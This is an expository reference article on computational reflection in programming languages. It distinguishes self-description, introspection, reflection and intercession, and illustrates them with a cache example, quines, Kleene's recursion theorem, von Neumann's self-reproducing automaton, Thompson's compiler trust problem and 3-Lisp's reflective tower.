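# Self-description, introspection, reflection and intercession in self-modifying software and AI systems

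## What the four terms mean and how to tell them apart

Software can carry information about itself, inspect itself while it runs, and change itself. Computer scientists have studied these abilities under the name "reflection" since the early 1980s, at first in programming languages. The same questions now come up for coding agents that edit their own source code and for language models that report on their own internal states. The terms self-description, introspection, reflection and intercession cover most of these abilities. They name different capabilities, though they are easily mistaken for near-synonyms or for steps on a single scale.

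A small example shows how the four terms differ. Suppose a program looks up prices over a slow network connection. To save time, it keeps recent answers in a cache and replaces the oldest entry when the cache is full. The manual that ships with the program gives the cache limit as 100 entries, but last month an operator raised the limit to 250 without updating the manual.

```
manual = "The cache holds at most 100 entries."
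limit  = 250    # the eviction code checks this number before it drops an entry
```

Now a user asks the program how many entries its cache can hold. If the program looks the answer up in its copy of the manual, it prints 100. The manual is a *self-description*, which is information about a system that the system holds or someone supplies to it. This information need not come from the system's current state or change with it. The manual was once correct, and nothing in the program broke when the manual became outdated.

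If the program fetches the value of `limit`, it prints 250. This is *introspection*, which means reading a representation of the system's own current state without changing that state.

Another version of the program keeps a settings record, a small model of its own operation that includes the cache limit. The programmer has connected this record to the eviction code so that a change to the limit in either one changes the other. When the operator raises the limit to 250, the record changes to 250. When the program calculates that today's traffic requires a limit of 400 and writes 400 in the record, the cache starts to hold up to 400 entries. This is *reflection*, which means computing with a self-representation that is causally connected to what it represents. A self-representation is the set of structures inside a system that stand for parts of that system.

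The program can also store 400 directly in `limit`, without using a manual or a settings record and without first reading the old value. This is *intercession*, which means changing the system's own running state or the rules by which an interpreter carries out its program. The version with the settings record also performs intercession each time it edits the record, but it does so through a model.

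### Causal connection, and two tests for it

These definitions depend mainly on the idea of causal connection. Maes, in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987), defined a reflective system as "a computational system which is about itself in a causally connected way". She started from ordinary programs, which are usually about some domain outside themselves and contain structures that represent it. A program is causally connected to its domain if a change in either one leads to a corresponding change in the other.

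Maes gives the example of a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If an external force moves the arm, the stored position changes to match, and if a computation changes the stored position, the arm moves there. A program can be linked to a representation of itself in the same way. The representation is then always accurate, and the program's state and behaviour always comply with it. Maes concluded that such a system can modify itself through its own computation.

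The connection has two halves, which we can call the upward link, by which changes in the system show up in its self-representation, and the downward link, by which edits to the self-representation take effect in the system. Both ideas are older than Maes's paper. Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, required the causal relationship to run from event to description and back again, and compared this to a magic kingdom where you can get the recipe from any cake and the cake from any recipe. He also described a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs a description of what she was doing when the boat went over, and a general description of herself won't help. Any better theory of paddling she arrives at has no effect until she gets back in the water and uses it.

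In a foreword to Smith's *Computational Reflections*, Henry Thompson traces the idea to Xerox's Palo Alto research centre in the 1970s, where Smith tried to describe the data structures of a knowledge-representation language in that same language. The group never completed the next version, in which data about other data would have helped run the system.

One can test both halves of the connection on a real system. To test the upward link, one changes the system and checks whether the representation changes to match; to test the downward link, one edits the representation and checks whether the behaviour changes to match.

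| Change the system: does the representation follow? | Edit the representation: does the behaviour follow? | What the system has | In the cache program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Self-description only | The manual, which still gives 100 after the operator's change; printing 500 in it makes no room for new entries |
| Yes | No | The means for introspection | A status page that displays the live limit; typing over the number alters the page and nothing else |
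| No | Yes | Control through a representation that can go stale | A settings file that takes effect whenever someone saves it; a change by live command never reaches the file |
| Yes | Yes | Reflection | The settings record with wiring in both directions |

The table is this reference's own arrangement of Maes's two clauses. Storing 400 directly in `limit` has no row in the table because it doesn't edit a representation. The tests classify representations by their links, and a program can change itself without having a representation.

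In the upward test, the change has to reach the system by a route that bypasses the representation, like the external force on the robot arm. Otherwise the two may agree only because someone wrote the same number in both places. The downward test requires observing what the system does, for example by sending 300 different prices through the cache and counting how many remain. Reading an edited number back out of the settings record proves only that the record stores what people put in it. Maes describes the representation as "always" accurate, and a record that refreshes once an hour falls short of that for up to an hour. A printout of the program's state is accurate when printed, and from then on it is a self-description like the manual.

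Both tests are worth running even when an author describes a system as causally connected, since some authors use the phrase for only one of the two links. *Object-Oriented Reflective Metalevel Architectures* defines it by the downward link alone, meaning that changes to the self-representation immediately appear in the process's state and behaviour. *What is Reflection?*, a documentation page for the Smalltalk programming environment Glamorous Toolkit, relies on the upward link when it calls a query about a program's code causally connected because the answer changes when the code does.

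A single data structure can contain items that pass both tests, only one, or neither. Maes's later journal article *Computational reflection* describes frames, the records in which some knowledge-based systems of the period stored facts together with information about those facts. Her frame for John's salary has slots for documentation, the date of last access, and whether outsiders may see the figure. The documentation slot is a string of text and fails both tests. A procedure updates the date whenever something retrieves the salary, so the date passes the upward test, but it fails the other because changing the date does not change when the salary was last retrieved. Another procedure checks the visibility slot before releasing the salary, so changing "yes" to "no" makes the system withhold the figure. That slot passes both tests, but rather trivially, because the procedure consults the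 slot itself.

A reflective system is easiest to build if it passes trivially in this way. In 1987 Maes observed that in most existing reflective languages, the representation that a program could reason about was also the one that ran the program, so the two could never differ. One of her examples was Smith's 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp in which programs can run code at the level of their own interpreter. The drawback is that the same representation has to be both a good basis for reasoning and fast enough to execute, and she noted that these requirements often conflict.

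The alternative is to keep two representations and make the interpreter reconcile them. The settings record might hold a statement such as "the cache must fit in 50 megabytes", and the interpreter would have to find a limit that makes the statement true. Maes called this declarative reflection and left open how fully it could be implemented.

A system that passes the tests for one aspect of itself may also fail them for another. The cache program may be reflective about its limit but have no representation of its rule for choosing which entry to drop. Maes conceded in a footnote that a self-representation never contains complete information about the system, and that some kernel must stay out of reach if the system is to keep running. *Reflection and Open Implementations* (Tanter, 2009) concludes that, because no programming language can expose every part of itself, there is no precise point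 at which a language with some reflective mechanisms becomes a reflective language. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a system is reflective about a particular aspect of itself than whether it is reflective in general.

### Turning a running program into data

A program can read its own state only if that state exists in a form the program can handle, and much of it normally does not. For example, the runtime system records which procedure called which and what remains to be done when each one finishes. The program depends on these records, but in many languages it has no way to refer to them.

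*Reification* makes such things available. The standard definition comes from a 1993 book chapter on the design of the Common Lisp Object System by Daniel Bobrow, Richard Gabriel and Jon L White (Gabriel's site, Dreamsongs, dates the book to 1992). They define reification as "the mechanism for encoding execution state as data", as quoted in Nierstrasz's lecture slides, *Reflection*. The same passage gives the usual definitions of the other terms. Reflection is a program's ability to manipulate, as data, something that represents its own state during execution. Introspection is its ability to observe that state and so to reason about it. Intercession is its ability "to modify its own execution state or alter its own interpretation or meaning".

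Nierstrasz gives an example from Smalltalk. A programmer wants execution to pause inside a procedure called `foo`, but only when another procedure, `bar`, has called it, directly or indirectly. An ordinary breakpoint would pause execution on every call to `foo`. Smalltalk has a special variable, `thisContext`, which reifies the current point of execution, turning it into an object that the program can examine. That object has a link to the one for the calling procedure, which links to its own caller, and so on back to the start of the run. The programmer's code follows these links and compares each procedure's name with `bar`. If it finds a match, it opens the debugger. If it reaches the end of the chain without one, it lets the program continue.

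The search itself is introspection. Whether the program could go further and rewrite the chain is a separate matter, which Tanter puts in terms of file permissions: introspection is read access to what the language has reified, and intercession is write access. He then separates the kind of access from the kind of thing on offer. A language may reify a program's structure, such as its classes and their members, or its behaviour, such as procedure calls and the stack of pending work. The tool that lists the classes in a programmer's editor needs only to read structure. A debugger reads both structure and behaviour and sometimes changes the behaviour as well. (Both usually examine some other program. The vocabulary carries over, but a system has to be its own subject before any of this counts as reflection.)

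Reification does not guarantee that a representation changes when the program does, or that editing the representation changes the program. A language could give a program a copy of its call chain that goes out of date at the next instruction, and editing that copy would not affect execution. The 1993 definitions therefore need Maes's condition beside them, because they describe what a program can do with a representation of itself but not what keeps that representation accurate.

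### Why the four are not rungs of a ladder

A system that can change itself may lack some of the other three capabilities: having facts about itself, looking at itself and modeling itself. The four therefore don't form a ranking in which each capability includes those below it, and it isn't safe to infer self-knowledge from self-modification.

The ranking fails because the terms name different kinds of things. A self-description is information, and introspection is an act of reading. Reflection depends on a link that runs both ways. Intercession is an act of changing, which can happen with or without the link.

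Self-modifying machine code can have intercession without the other three. In the stored-program design that Tanter credits to John von Neumann, instructions sit in the same memory as data, so one instruction can overwrite another. Suppose memory cell 40 holds the number that the processor executes as "add", and an instruction in cell 12 replaces it with the number for "subtract". After the processor executes cell 12, the program subtracts where it used to add. The program never read cell 40 to check what it held. It has no structure that represents the instruction there as an addition, and no description of itself.

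Some would describe this case differently. Wikipedia's *Reflection (computer programming)* calls the assembly languages of the earliest computers "inherently reflective" because programs could define instructions as data and modify themselves. This view has some merit. If the best reflective languages use one structure both to represent the program and to run it, then cell 40 could arguably count as the program's representation of itself, since editing it changes the program's behaviour.

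Maes's definition requires structures that are *about* the system, and it is hard to find anything in the overwriting program that treats the number in cell 40 as being about anything. Smith's *Computational Reflections* considers a computer's memory divided into a part that holds the program and a part that holds the data. Changing either part while holding the other fixed will, in general, change the machine's behaviour. The bit patterns do not settle which change counts as running a new program and which as running the same program on new data, so that distinction is an interpretation from outside. Similarly, the machine code's behaviour shows that it changes itself, but an onlooker has to add the claim that it represents itself. It would be a different case if a program decoded the number in cell 40 as an addition, compared this with its goal, and replaced the number for that reason,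 even though the final store instruction could be identical.

The ladder also fails because a program can have excellent introspection and no way to act on it, like the status page in the table. Most debugging logs are like this. And a system that can both read and change its own settings may never change them.

Maes's definition is a better guide than her examples, which are looser. Her list of reflective computations includes performance statistics, tracing, self-optimisation, reasoning about what to compute next, and self-modification "e.g. in learning systems". Performance statistics need only the upward link, because editing the record of a program's running time doesn't make the program faster. Self-modification need not involve a self-representation.

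### Where authors use the words differently

Much of the confusion about these four terms comes from the literature, where each has had several meanings over decades of use.

"Reflection" is the least consistently defined of the four terms. Some sources use it to mean only introspection. The GNU manual for GOOPS, an object system for the language Scheme, introduces "introspection, or reflection" as the ability to obtain information about objects while a program runs. Course notes often leave it unclear whether reflection must include modification. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Reflection in Programming* (2026), for example, describes a program examining its own code and "possibly modifying it". LibreTexts' *Reflection* requires both introspection and intercession, and therefore classifies Java as introspective but not reflective.

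The University of Bern's *Reflectivity Cheat Sheet* expresses this as "Reflection = Introspection + Intercession". The equation holds there because the cheat sheet already requires a causal connection and defines both terms as operations on the self-representation. Without those conditions, it fails. If the cache program can read its cache limit but not change it, and can overwrite its logging setting but not read it, then it has both introspection and intercession in the ordinary wide senses of the words. Yet nothing in it passes both tests, because having the two abilities doesn't connect what the program can read to what it can change.

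Daniel Friedman and Mitchell Wand used "reflection" more narrowly than any of these. In their 1980s account, which Tanter summarises, reification packages the interpreter's state and passes it to the program, and reflection is only the reverse, downward step, in which values from the program become the interpreter's state again.

Sources disagree about what a system must change for the change to count as "intercession". The University of Bern says it must change its self-representation. Bobrow, Gabriel and White's 1993 definition requires a change to the program's execution state, or to its interpretation or meaning. LibreTexts describes modifying the structures that define the language, and so changing the language. Storing 400 directly into `limit` meets only the 1993 definition, because it changes the execution state but neither a self-representation nor the language. Editing an object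 that controls how the language finds the procedure to run when one object calls another would meet all three.

The 1993 wording makes intercession too broad to be a useful term, because nearly every program modifies its execution state nearly all the time, for example by adding a price to the cache. Maes distinguishes computation about a program's external domain from computation that contributes to the program's own internal organisation. A workable limit is to count only the second kind as intercession, which includes changing the cache limit but not adding a price. The boundary is not always sharp, but it excludes ordinary assignments.

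Smith's later usage differs from all of these. According to a footnote in Maes's *Computational reflection*, Smith (1986), in *Varieties of Self-Reference*, adopted a new definition under which what Maes calls reflection is only introspection. The stricter definition requires a reflective system to represent and reason about itself in relation to the world, for instance about whether its data accurately represent their subject. A cache program that models and adjusts its own limit would still be only introspective. To be reflective, it might have to work out that its cached prices no longer match what the shops are charging. Maes added that nobody had yet built a concrete system of this sort.

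The change was less abrupt than her footnote makes it sound. In 1984 Smith had already described reflection "in its most general sense" as covering an agent's behaviour and situation in the world as well as its internal thought processes. He presented the version in 3-Lisp as a limited and rather introspective first step.

From here on, the four terms mean what they meant in the cache program. "Reflection" follows Maes and requires a link in both directions, so it is never a synonym for introspection. It does not include Smith's further requirement about the outside world. "Intercession" follows the wide definition of 1993, restricted to changes in how a system operates. A narrower sense would leave no term for the machine code that overwrites its own instructions, or for any other system that changes itself without a model of what it is changing. Where an author means something narrower,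 this is noted.

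## Programs that carry a description of themselves

A program can carry a much better self-description than the cache program's manual, which was one sentence long and out of date. It can hold its whole source code, correct to the last character, without reading anything about itself while it runs. Programmers call a program that prints its own source a *quine*.

### Building a quine

A program cannot print its own source code by quoting all of it inside a `print` statement, because the program is always longer than the text it quotes. For example, `print('hello')` prints the word hello. Quoting that program inside another `print` gives `print("print('hello')")`, which prints the shorter program rather than itself. Adding another layer of quotation doesn't help.

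What works is a text with a gap in it, which the program fills with that same text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a Python example that comes down to this line:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first statement stores a template under the name `s`. The template is the program's own text, except that `%r` stands where the quoted string should be. The second statement computes `s % s`, which inserts the value on the right into the template on the left. Here both are the same string. Python replaces `%r` with that string in quotation marks and turns `%%` into a single percent sign. The result is the text of the program, made up of `s = `, the template in quotation marks, and `; print(s % s)`.

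Python computes the output from `s`, a constant that the programmer typed. The program never inspects itself. Deleting the program's file after Python has loaded it would not change the output.

The upward test is to add `; print(7)` at the end of the line, outside the quotation marks. The program now prints the old line, without the addition, and then a 7. Changing the program did not change its description. A program that opened its own file and printed the contents would have printed the addition too.

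A quine can do other things besides print itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed a longer quine written in C. He pointed out that such a program can carry any amount of "excess baggage" and reproduce it along with the rest, as his did with a comment.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that the same trick works for every computation. Whatever one wants a program to do with its own source code, provided a computer could do it at all, some program does it. In symbols, for every computable function f of two inputs there is a program e such that, for every input x,

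φₑ(x) = f(e, x)

The left side is the output of program e on input x. On the right, e appears again as data, so f can use the program's complete text. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) describes f as a "blueprint" for what to do with that text. If f(e, x) = e, the theorem yields a quine. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives another example, a program that prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise.

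*Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) gives a one-line proof, expanded here. Let S be the operation that takes a two-input program p and a value t and writes out a new program, S(p, t), which is p with its first input set to t. Write a program d that, given t and x, computes f(S(t, t), x), and let e be S(d, d). Running e on x means running d on the inputs d and x, which gives f(S(d, d), x) by the definition of d. Since e is S(d, d), this result is f(e, x).

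The step S(d, d) corresponds to `s % s` in the quine, which inserts a text into its own gap. When students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he said he had just "fiddled around" with the operation S, though according to Moschovakis he was perhaps being facetious.

So e computes its text from a constant and needs no access to its own memory. The text is also complete in a strong sense, because together with the rules of the language it determines what e will do on every input. But it doesn't determine which inputs have arrived. If an operator raises the cache limit to 250 while the program runs, the source code doesn't change, so printing it would not reveal the new limit.

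A related theorem is usually credited to Hartley Rogers, though some authors name it after Kleene. It states that for any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves the same as f(e), although the text of e and f(e) may differ. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) considers the case where f adds 1 to a program's number. No number equals itself plus 1, but the theorem implies that some two consecutively numbered programs compute the same function.

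Kleene's version has a recent practical use. Suppose two servers must check each other's code before exchanging confidential data, by comparing fingerprints calculated from the code. Writing server A's fingerprint into B's code changes B's fingerprint, and writing B's new fingerprint into A's code changes A's, so the updates never end. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) solves this with a version of the theorem for several programs at once. Each program carries a shared block of data from which it can rebuild the exact source of both, and it calculates the other's fingerprint when needed.

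### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

A quine only has to produce text, but John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine like itself out of loose parts. His 1949 lectures, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), started from a puzzle. A machine that makes another seems to need a complete description of its product as well as rules for building it, so it should be more complicated than anything it makes. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves.

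Von Neumann's machine has three units and a tape that holds a description. The constructor reads a description and builds the thing described from surrounding parts. The copier duplicates any tape. The control unit has the copier make two copies of the tape, then has the constructor build from one copy, using it up, and attaches the other to the finished product. If the tape describes the constructor, copier and control unit, the product is a second machine with its own tape.

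There is no circle in this, because von Neumann could specify all three units before deciding what the tape would describe. (The parent does give away its only description. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, noted that making three copies would let it keep one.)

The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as text to copy. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, this double use avoids an infinite regress. If the tape had to describe itself as well as the machine, it would need a description of that description, and so on. It doesn't have to describe itself because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The quine also uses `s` twice, as the template on the left of the percent sign and as the text inserted into it on the right.

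A later version of the design, set in a grid of cells, needed roughly 200,000 cells for one machine and its tape. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento describes the first implementation, which came only in 1995 and included some simplifications.

Von Neumann gave two reasons for storing the machine's description on a tape instead of having the machine examine itself. To find out what state a part is in, the machine has to stimulate it, and in a working machine the stimulus may set off other parts and change what is being observed. A tape stays unchanged while it is read. He also thought it very likely that a machine deriving its description from its own working parts would run into logical paradoxes, though he offered no proof.

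Burks called the two approaches passive and active, and they correspond closely to self-description and introspection. Neither reason rules out introspection in general. Smalltalk programs, for example, read their own chain of procedure calls, but from a record that the runtime system keeps for them.

The tape also lets the machine build something other than a copy of itself. Suppose the tape describes the three units plus a fourth that the parent doesn't have. The parent then builds a machine with all four units and attaches a copy of the tape. The offspring has the new unit and passes it on, while the parent still has three. A random change to the tape also affects the offspring. If the change falls in the description of the fourth unit, the offspring inherits a variant of that unit. If it falls in the description of the constructor, copier or control unit, the offspring is sterile. A random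 change to one of those three units in the parent usually prevents the parent from reproducing properly.

The same thing happens in the quine if one adds `; print(7)` *inside* the quotation marks:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s); print(7)'; print(s % s)
```

This program prints one line of source code and no 7. Running that line as a program prints the line itself and then a 7. The quine therefore also fails the downward test, because editing the description changed what the next program does but not the current program's instructions.

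### How a complete description can be false

In the cases so far, a description became wrong because someone changed the program and forgot to update the text. Thompson described a case in which the text is complete and maintained but still doesn't match the program that runs.

Thompson's example is a compiler, the program that translates source code into a binary, the instructions that a processor carries out. The C compiler is written in C, so an older compiler produces each new one. Thompson first describes a harmless consequence, using `\v`, which in C stands for the vertical tab character, code number 11. To add this rule to the compiler, a programmer writes 11 in its source and compiles it. The new binary can now translate `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v` itself. The source for that rule then no longer contains the number, and each new binary gets it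 from the binary that compiled it.

Unwanted behaviour can persist in the same way. An altered compiler binary can detect when it is compiling the compiler's own source and add the alteration to the result. To do this, the alteration must carry its own description, as a quine does. Whoever planted it can then restore the clean source. A reader who checks every line will find nothing wrong, but compiling that source with the altered binary will still produce an altered compiler. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against this.

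The clean source is complete, and an unaltered compiler would turn it into exactly the program it appears to be. Kleene's theorem gives no protection here because it takes the rules of the language as given, and on a real machine the compiler determines how those rules are carried out. A quine compiled with an altered compiler could print its source perfectly and also do something else.

Imamura faced a milder form of this gap. If a server runs source code directly, the other server can calculate the fingerprint from the text, but if it runs a binary, the other server has to rebuild that binary from source. The fingerprints then match only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical binary. In his test, rebuilding took about 100 times as long as fingerprinting the source. A match would still not expose an altered compiler that both sides used, because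 the fingerprint depends on what the source and the build tools produce together.

### Frames, where the system consults the description

A quine contains all of its text and uses it only for printing. The frames of 1970s and 1980s knowledge systems, like the one for John's salary, contained far less information about the system, but the systems used some of it in their work. Another frame in Maes records that John is 27. Along with his age, it records who entered the item and when, a constraint that the age must be between 0 and 100, and the other facts that depend on it, such as whether John is an adult.

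When someone proposes a new age, the interpreter checks whether the item can be modified, whether the value is of the right type, and whether it meets the constraint. An age of 130 fails. If the new age is 28, the interpreter stores it, records who supplied it, and marks the facts that depended on the old value as undefined, so the system has to work out again whether John is an adult.

As in the salary frame, the fields differ in which of the two tests they pass. The author's name fails both, and the record of where the value came from passes only the upward test. The constraint passes both because the interpreter applies it directly. If someone lowers the limit from 100 to 20, the interpreter will reject the next attempt to enter 28.

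Almost all commercial tools for building expert systems adopted such facilities, but Maes regarded these early uses of reflection as ad hoc. Someone had to decide in advance which fields the interpreter would consult, and any other field served only as documentation.

### What self-description alone allows

A system that has only a description of itself can copy itself, and it can edit the description to build a modified successor. Zhang and colleagues based a self-improvement scheme on the second ability. In it, a program that holds its own source simulates that source for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and writes out a modified version. The modified version then does the same, producing a sequence of programs.

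They call the self-simulation "introspection", a term they take from the mathematician Nigel Cutland. The simulated run starts afresh from the text and doesn't depend on the current state of the program running it, so it isn't introspection as defined here.

Their equation for the scheme also doesn't match their prose. It uses Rogers's version of the theorem, which guarantees a program that behaves the same as its transformed version. If the transformation is meant to be an improvement, the equation, read literally, describes a program whose behaviour the improvement doesn't change. Kleene's version gives what their prose describes, a program that outputs a modified copy of its own source.

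A successor can only be as good as the description it is built from. If an operator repairs a fault in the running parent by hand without updating the description, the successor starts out with the old fault. The same caution applies to AI systems that build successors.

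## How 3-Lisp lets a program reach its own interpreter

The interpreter of a frame system reads only the fields that its designer provided for. A program can change the contents of those fields, but not what the interpreter does with them. Smith's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), presented 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp that goes much further by letting programmers write procedures that run inside the interpreter while it is interpreting their program.

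### Expression, environment and continuation

Lisp puts the operation first, so `(/ x y)` divides x by y. Suppose x is 36 and y is 12, and the interpreter has just fetched the value of x and come to y. At that moment it keeps three things:

- the *expression* it is working on, which is `y`
- the *environment*, which records which names have which values: x is 36 and y is 12
- the *continuation*, which is what remains to be done: divide 36 by the value of this expression, then pass on the result

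A continuation usually takes the form of a function with one input. Calling this one with 12 carries out the rest of the program.

A Lisp interpreter can itself be a Lisp program, because Lisp programs are made of the same lists and symbols as Lisp data. Such an interpreter is *meta-circular*, meaning that it is written in the language it interprets. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983), a draft from Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, gives the core of 3-Lisp's interpreter in about thirty lines. Its main procedure, `normalise`, takes an expression, an environment and a continuation. If the expression is a number, `normalise` passes it to the continuation. If it is a name, `normalise` looks up its value in the environment and passes that to the continuation. If it is a procedure call, the interpreter works out which procedure to use, then the arguments,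 then the procedure's body, and extends the continuation whenever it must return to unfinished work.

In an ordinary Lisp, a meta-circular interpreter is only a self-description. Smith points out that it cannot look up the value the real interpreter has given a variable, and that a "quit" command in the program it interprets does not stop the interpreter itself. The meta-circular interpreter and the real one have separate environments and continuations.

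(The name `normalise` comes from another of Smith's concerns. In ordinary Lisp, evaluating `(+ 2 3)` gives 5, which stands for the same number, but evaluating `'x`, a name for the symbol x, gives the symbol itself. Smith thought that a language for handling programs as data should keep names apart from the things they name, so his interpreter simplifies expressions and never silently replaces a name with its object. Des Rivières notes that a reflective language could do without this reform.)

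### A procedure that runs one level up

3-Lisp connects a program to its interpreter with one extra line in the interpreter. For an ordinary procedure, the interpreter works out the arguments and then the body. If the programmer has marked the procedure as *reflective*, the interpreter calls it without working out the arguments, and passes it their text, the current environment and the current continuation. The procedure then runs as if it were part of the interpreter, one level above the program that called it. It returns control by calling the continuation with a value.

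Even `if` is a reflective procedure in 3-Lisp. An ordinary procedure would evaluate both branches before choosing between them, whereas a reflective one can evaluate the condition first and then only the branch it needs. A reflective procedure can also ignore the continuation it receives and call one saved earlier. Des Rivières uses this to define `catch`, which lets a program abandon a half-finished computation and carry on from an earlier point.

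Maes gives an example that both reads and changes the environment. Her procedure returns a variable's value if it has one, and otherwise sets the variable to 1. Rewritten in a simpler form, it is:

```
(define-reflect boundp-else-bind-to-one (name env cont)
  (if (binding name env)
      (cont (binding name env))
      (cont (rebind name 1 env))))
```

Suppose a program sets x to 36, gives y no value, and evaluates `(/ x (boundp-else-bind-to-one y))`. An ordinary attempt to use y would end in an error. With the reflective procedure, the following happens:

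1. The interpreter fetches 36 for x and reaches the inner call. The continuation is now "divide 36 by the value of this call and pass on the result".
2. Because the procedure is reflective, the interpreter hands it the symbol `y` itself, the environment and that continuation.
3. `(binding name env)` searches the environment for y and finds nothing. This step is introspection, since it reads the state of the running program without changing it.
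4. `(rebind name 1 env)` sets y to 1 in the environment. This step is intercession.
5. `(cont ...)` calls the continuation with 1. The interpreter resumes, divides 36 by 1 and returns 36.

If the program has set y to 12, the search in the third step finds 12. The procedure then skips the rebinding, so this run involves introspection but no intercession. It passes 12 to the continuation, and the result is 3.

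The answer 36 does not prove that the new value of y reached the running program, because a procedure that passed 1 to the continuation and left the environment alone would also produce 36. A program that uses y again afterwards, such as `(+ (/ x (boundp-else-bind-to-one y)) y)`, can test this. It returns 37 if the rebinding took effect, and stops at the second y with an error if the rebinding changed only a copy of the environment. Maes describes `env` and `cont` as causally connected to the real environment and continuation, so the result should be 37.

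She also warned against using reflection this way while a program is under development. A variable without a value may mean that the programmer made a mistake, and silently filling in a 1 hides it. More broadly, she worried that the source code of a reflective program is not a reliable guide to its behaviour, since the program may have changed its own code or the interpreter running it.

### Why the procedure has to step back

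Smith considered a simpler alternative to running the procedure one level up, with two procedures at the program's own level. `get-state` would return the current environment and continuation as data, and `set-state` would put new ones in force.

The trouble with `get-state` is that the continuation it returns begins by receiving the result of that same call. In one of Smith's examples, a program stores the environment and continuation under two names, prints the environment, and then calls the continuation with the two words "thats all". This takes the program back to the point where it stored the environment and continuation, and it stores the two words in their place. It then prints "thats", tries to call "all" as a continuation, and stops with an error.

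A programmer could write a helper procedure to strip the unwanted steps from the continuation, but calling the helper may add more. Smith concluded that this design offers a view of the interpreter without "an adequate place to stand in order to do the looking". A reflective procedure has such a place because its own unfinished work belongs to the level above, so the continuation it receives contains only the work of the program below.

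Smith set three requirements for procedural reflection:

- At any point in a computation, a full description of its state must be available for inspection and modification.
- It must be possible to resume the computation from such a description, including a modified one.
- The procedures that work with these descriptions must themselves be open to the same treatment, to any depth.

He also expected any reflective system to have six general properties. Its self-reference has to be causally connected and depends on some theory of how the system works. A process reflects by stepping back to examine what it was doing a moment earlier; it cannot observe itself in the act of observing. Reflecting gives it finer control over steps that would otherwise happen automatically. Its detachment is only partial, because the reflecting code relies on its own environment and continuation, which it is not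 examining. Finally, the ability to reflect has to be part of the language's core. Any general-purpose language can express a model of itself, but a program cannot connect that model to the real interpreter unless the language provides a way.

### Running an infinite tower on a finite machine

Smith's third requirement creates a regress. `boundp-else-bind-to-one` is itself a 3-Lisp program, so something must interpret it. If it calls another reflective procedure, that procedure must receive the environment and continuation of `boundp-else-bind-to-one`. 3-Lisp therefore has an interpreter for the interpreter, another for that one, and so on without end. Des Rivières numbers the levels, with the user's program at level 0, its interpreter at level 1, and that interpreter's interpreter at level 2. Every level above 0 runs the same code but has its own state.

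According to Smith, the regress is harmless because the tower contains only a finite amount of information. Above some level, each interpreter is running a copy of itself, and the language's designers know exactly what that involves without running it.

Des Rivières turned this observation into a method. He calls a level "boring" if the only code it interprets is the interpreter's own. A program's *degree of introspection* is the number of the highest level that is not boring. An ordinary program has degree 1, because level 1 interprets the user's code, while level 2 and everything above it interpret only the interpreter. If the user writes a reflective procedure and calls it, that procedure runs at level 1, so level 2 has to interpret it and the degree rises to 2. Des Rivières's use of "introspection" is broader than the definition used here, since it covers reflective procedures that change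 things.

Suppose a conventional language implementation, which des Rivières calls G, can run any program of degree 1. Such an implementation isn't hard to get, since 3-Lisp without user-written reflective procedures is much like Scheme, an established Lisp dialect. To run a program of degree 2, G can run the 3-Lisp interpreter, which runs the program. The interpreter and its program together count as a degree 1 computation for G. A program of degree n needs n − 1 copies of the interpreter between it and G.

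The degree is unlikely to be known in advance. A crude solution is to begin with G alone and start over with one more copy of the interpreter whenever G meets a call it can't handle. (To avoid repeating effects on the outside world, G would keep a record of all input and output and replay it.)

A better solution avoids the restart. G uses its own internal state to construct the state the missing interpreter would have had if it had been running from the beginning, then moves up a level and continues from there. Des Rivières and Smith call this a "level-shifting" implementation in a later draft with the same title. It relies on the assumption that all the higher levels would have been boring until the shift.

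Moving down again is harder. Each extra level of interpretation typically slows a program by orders of magnitude, so G should move down from a level as soon as it becomes boring. But user code that ran there may have left what des Rivières calls a "time bomb", a change that takes effect only later. G can safely ignore a level only if it can return as soon as something happens there. Des Rivières thought it would be very difficult in general to tell when G can do this, although he promised in his draft an efficient solution for 3-Lisp.

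Smith's original implementation also creates levels on demand. *3-lisp*, a web page by a programmer who retyped the source code from the thesis, reports that the code runs on a modern Lisp system after a few changes. The page calls it remarkably fast but gives no timings, while the original source describes the implementation as extremely inefficient.

A 3-Lisp program never reaches G, the underlying implementation, no matter how many levels it climbs. It finds another copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter at each level, while G remains a fixed core that the program cannot modify. Smith similarly noted that running a reflective language did not make his own computer, a PDP-10, reflective.

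### Brown and an account of the tower without reflection

The weakness of explaining 3-Lisp with an interpreter written in 3-Lisp is that readers must already understand reflection to follow the explanation. Wand and Friedman (1988) avoided this in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* by describing a tower in Scheme without using any of the features they wanted to explain. Their reflective language is called Brown.

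The description of the reflective language Brown adds a fourth item, the *metacontinuation*, to the expression, environment and continuation. It represents everything waiting in the levels above and can be thought of as a list of continuations, one for each level. Only the lowest interpreter runs. When a program calls Brown's equivalent of a reflective procedure, the system takes the first continuation off the list and runs the procedure with it. When that procedure starts an interpreter below itself, the system puts the current continuation back on the list. The list is infinite, but a short recursive definition describes it because every level begins with the same loop, which reads an expression, evaluates it and prints the result.

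A user can see this by typing `(exit 'foo)` at level 0, which ends that interpreter and makes the word foo appear at level 1 with a new prompt. Another `exit` leads to level 2, and the user can continue this way indefinitely.

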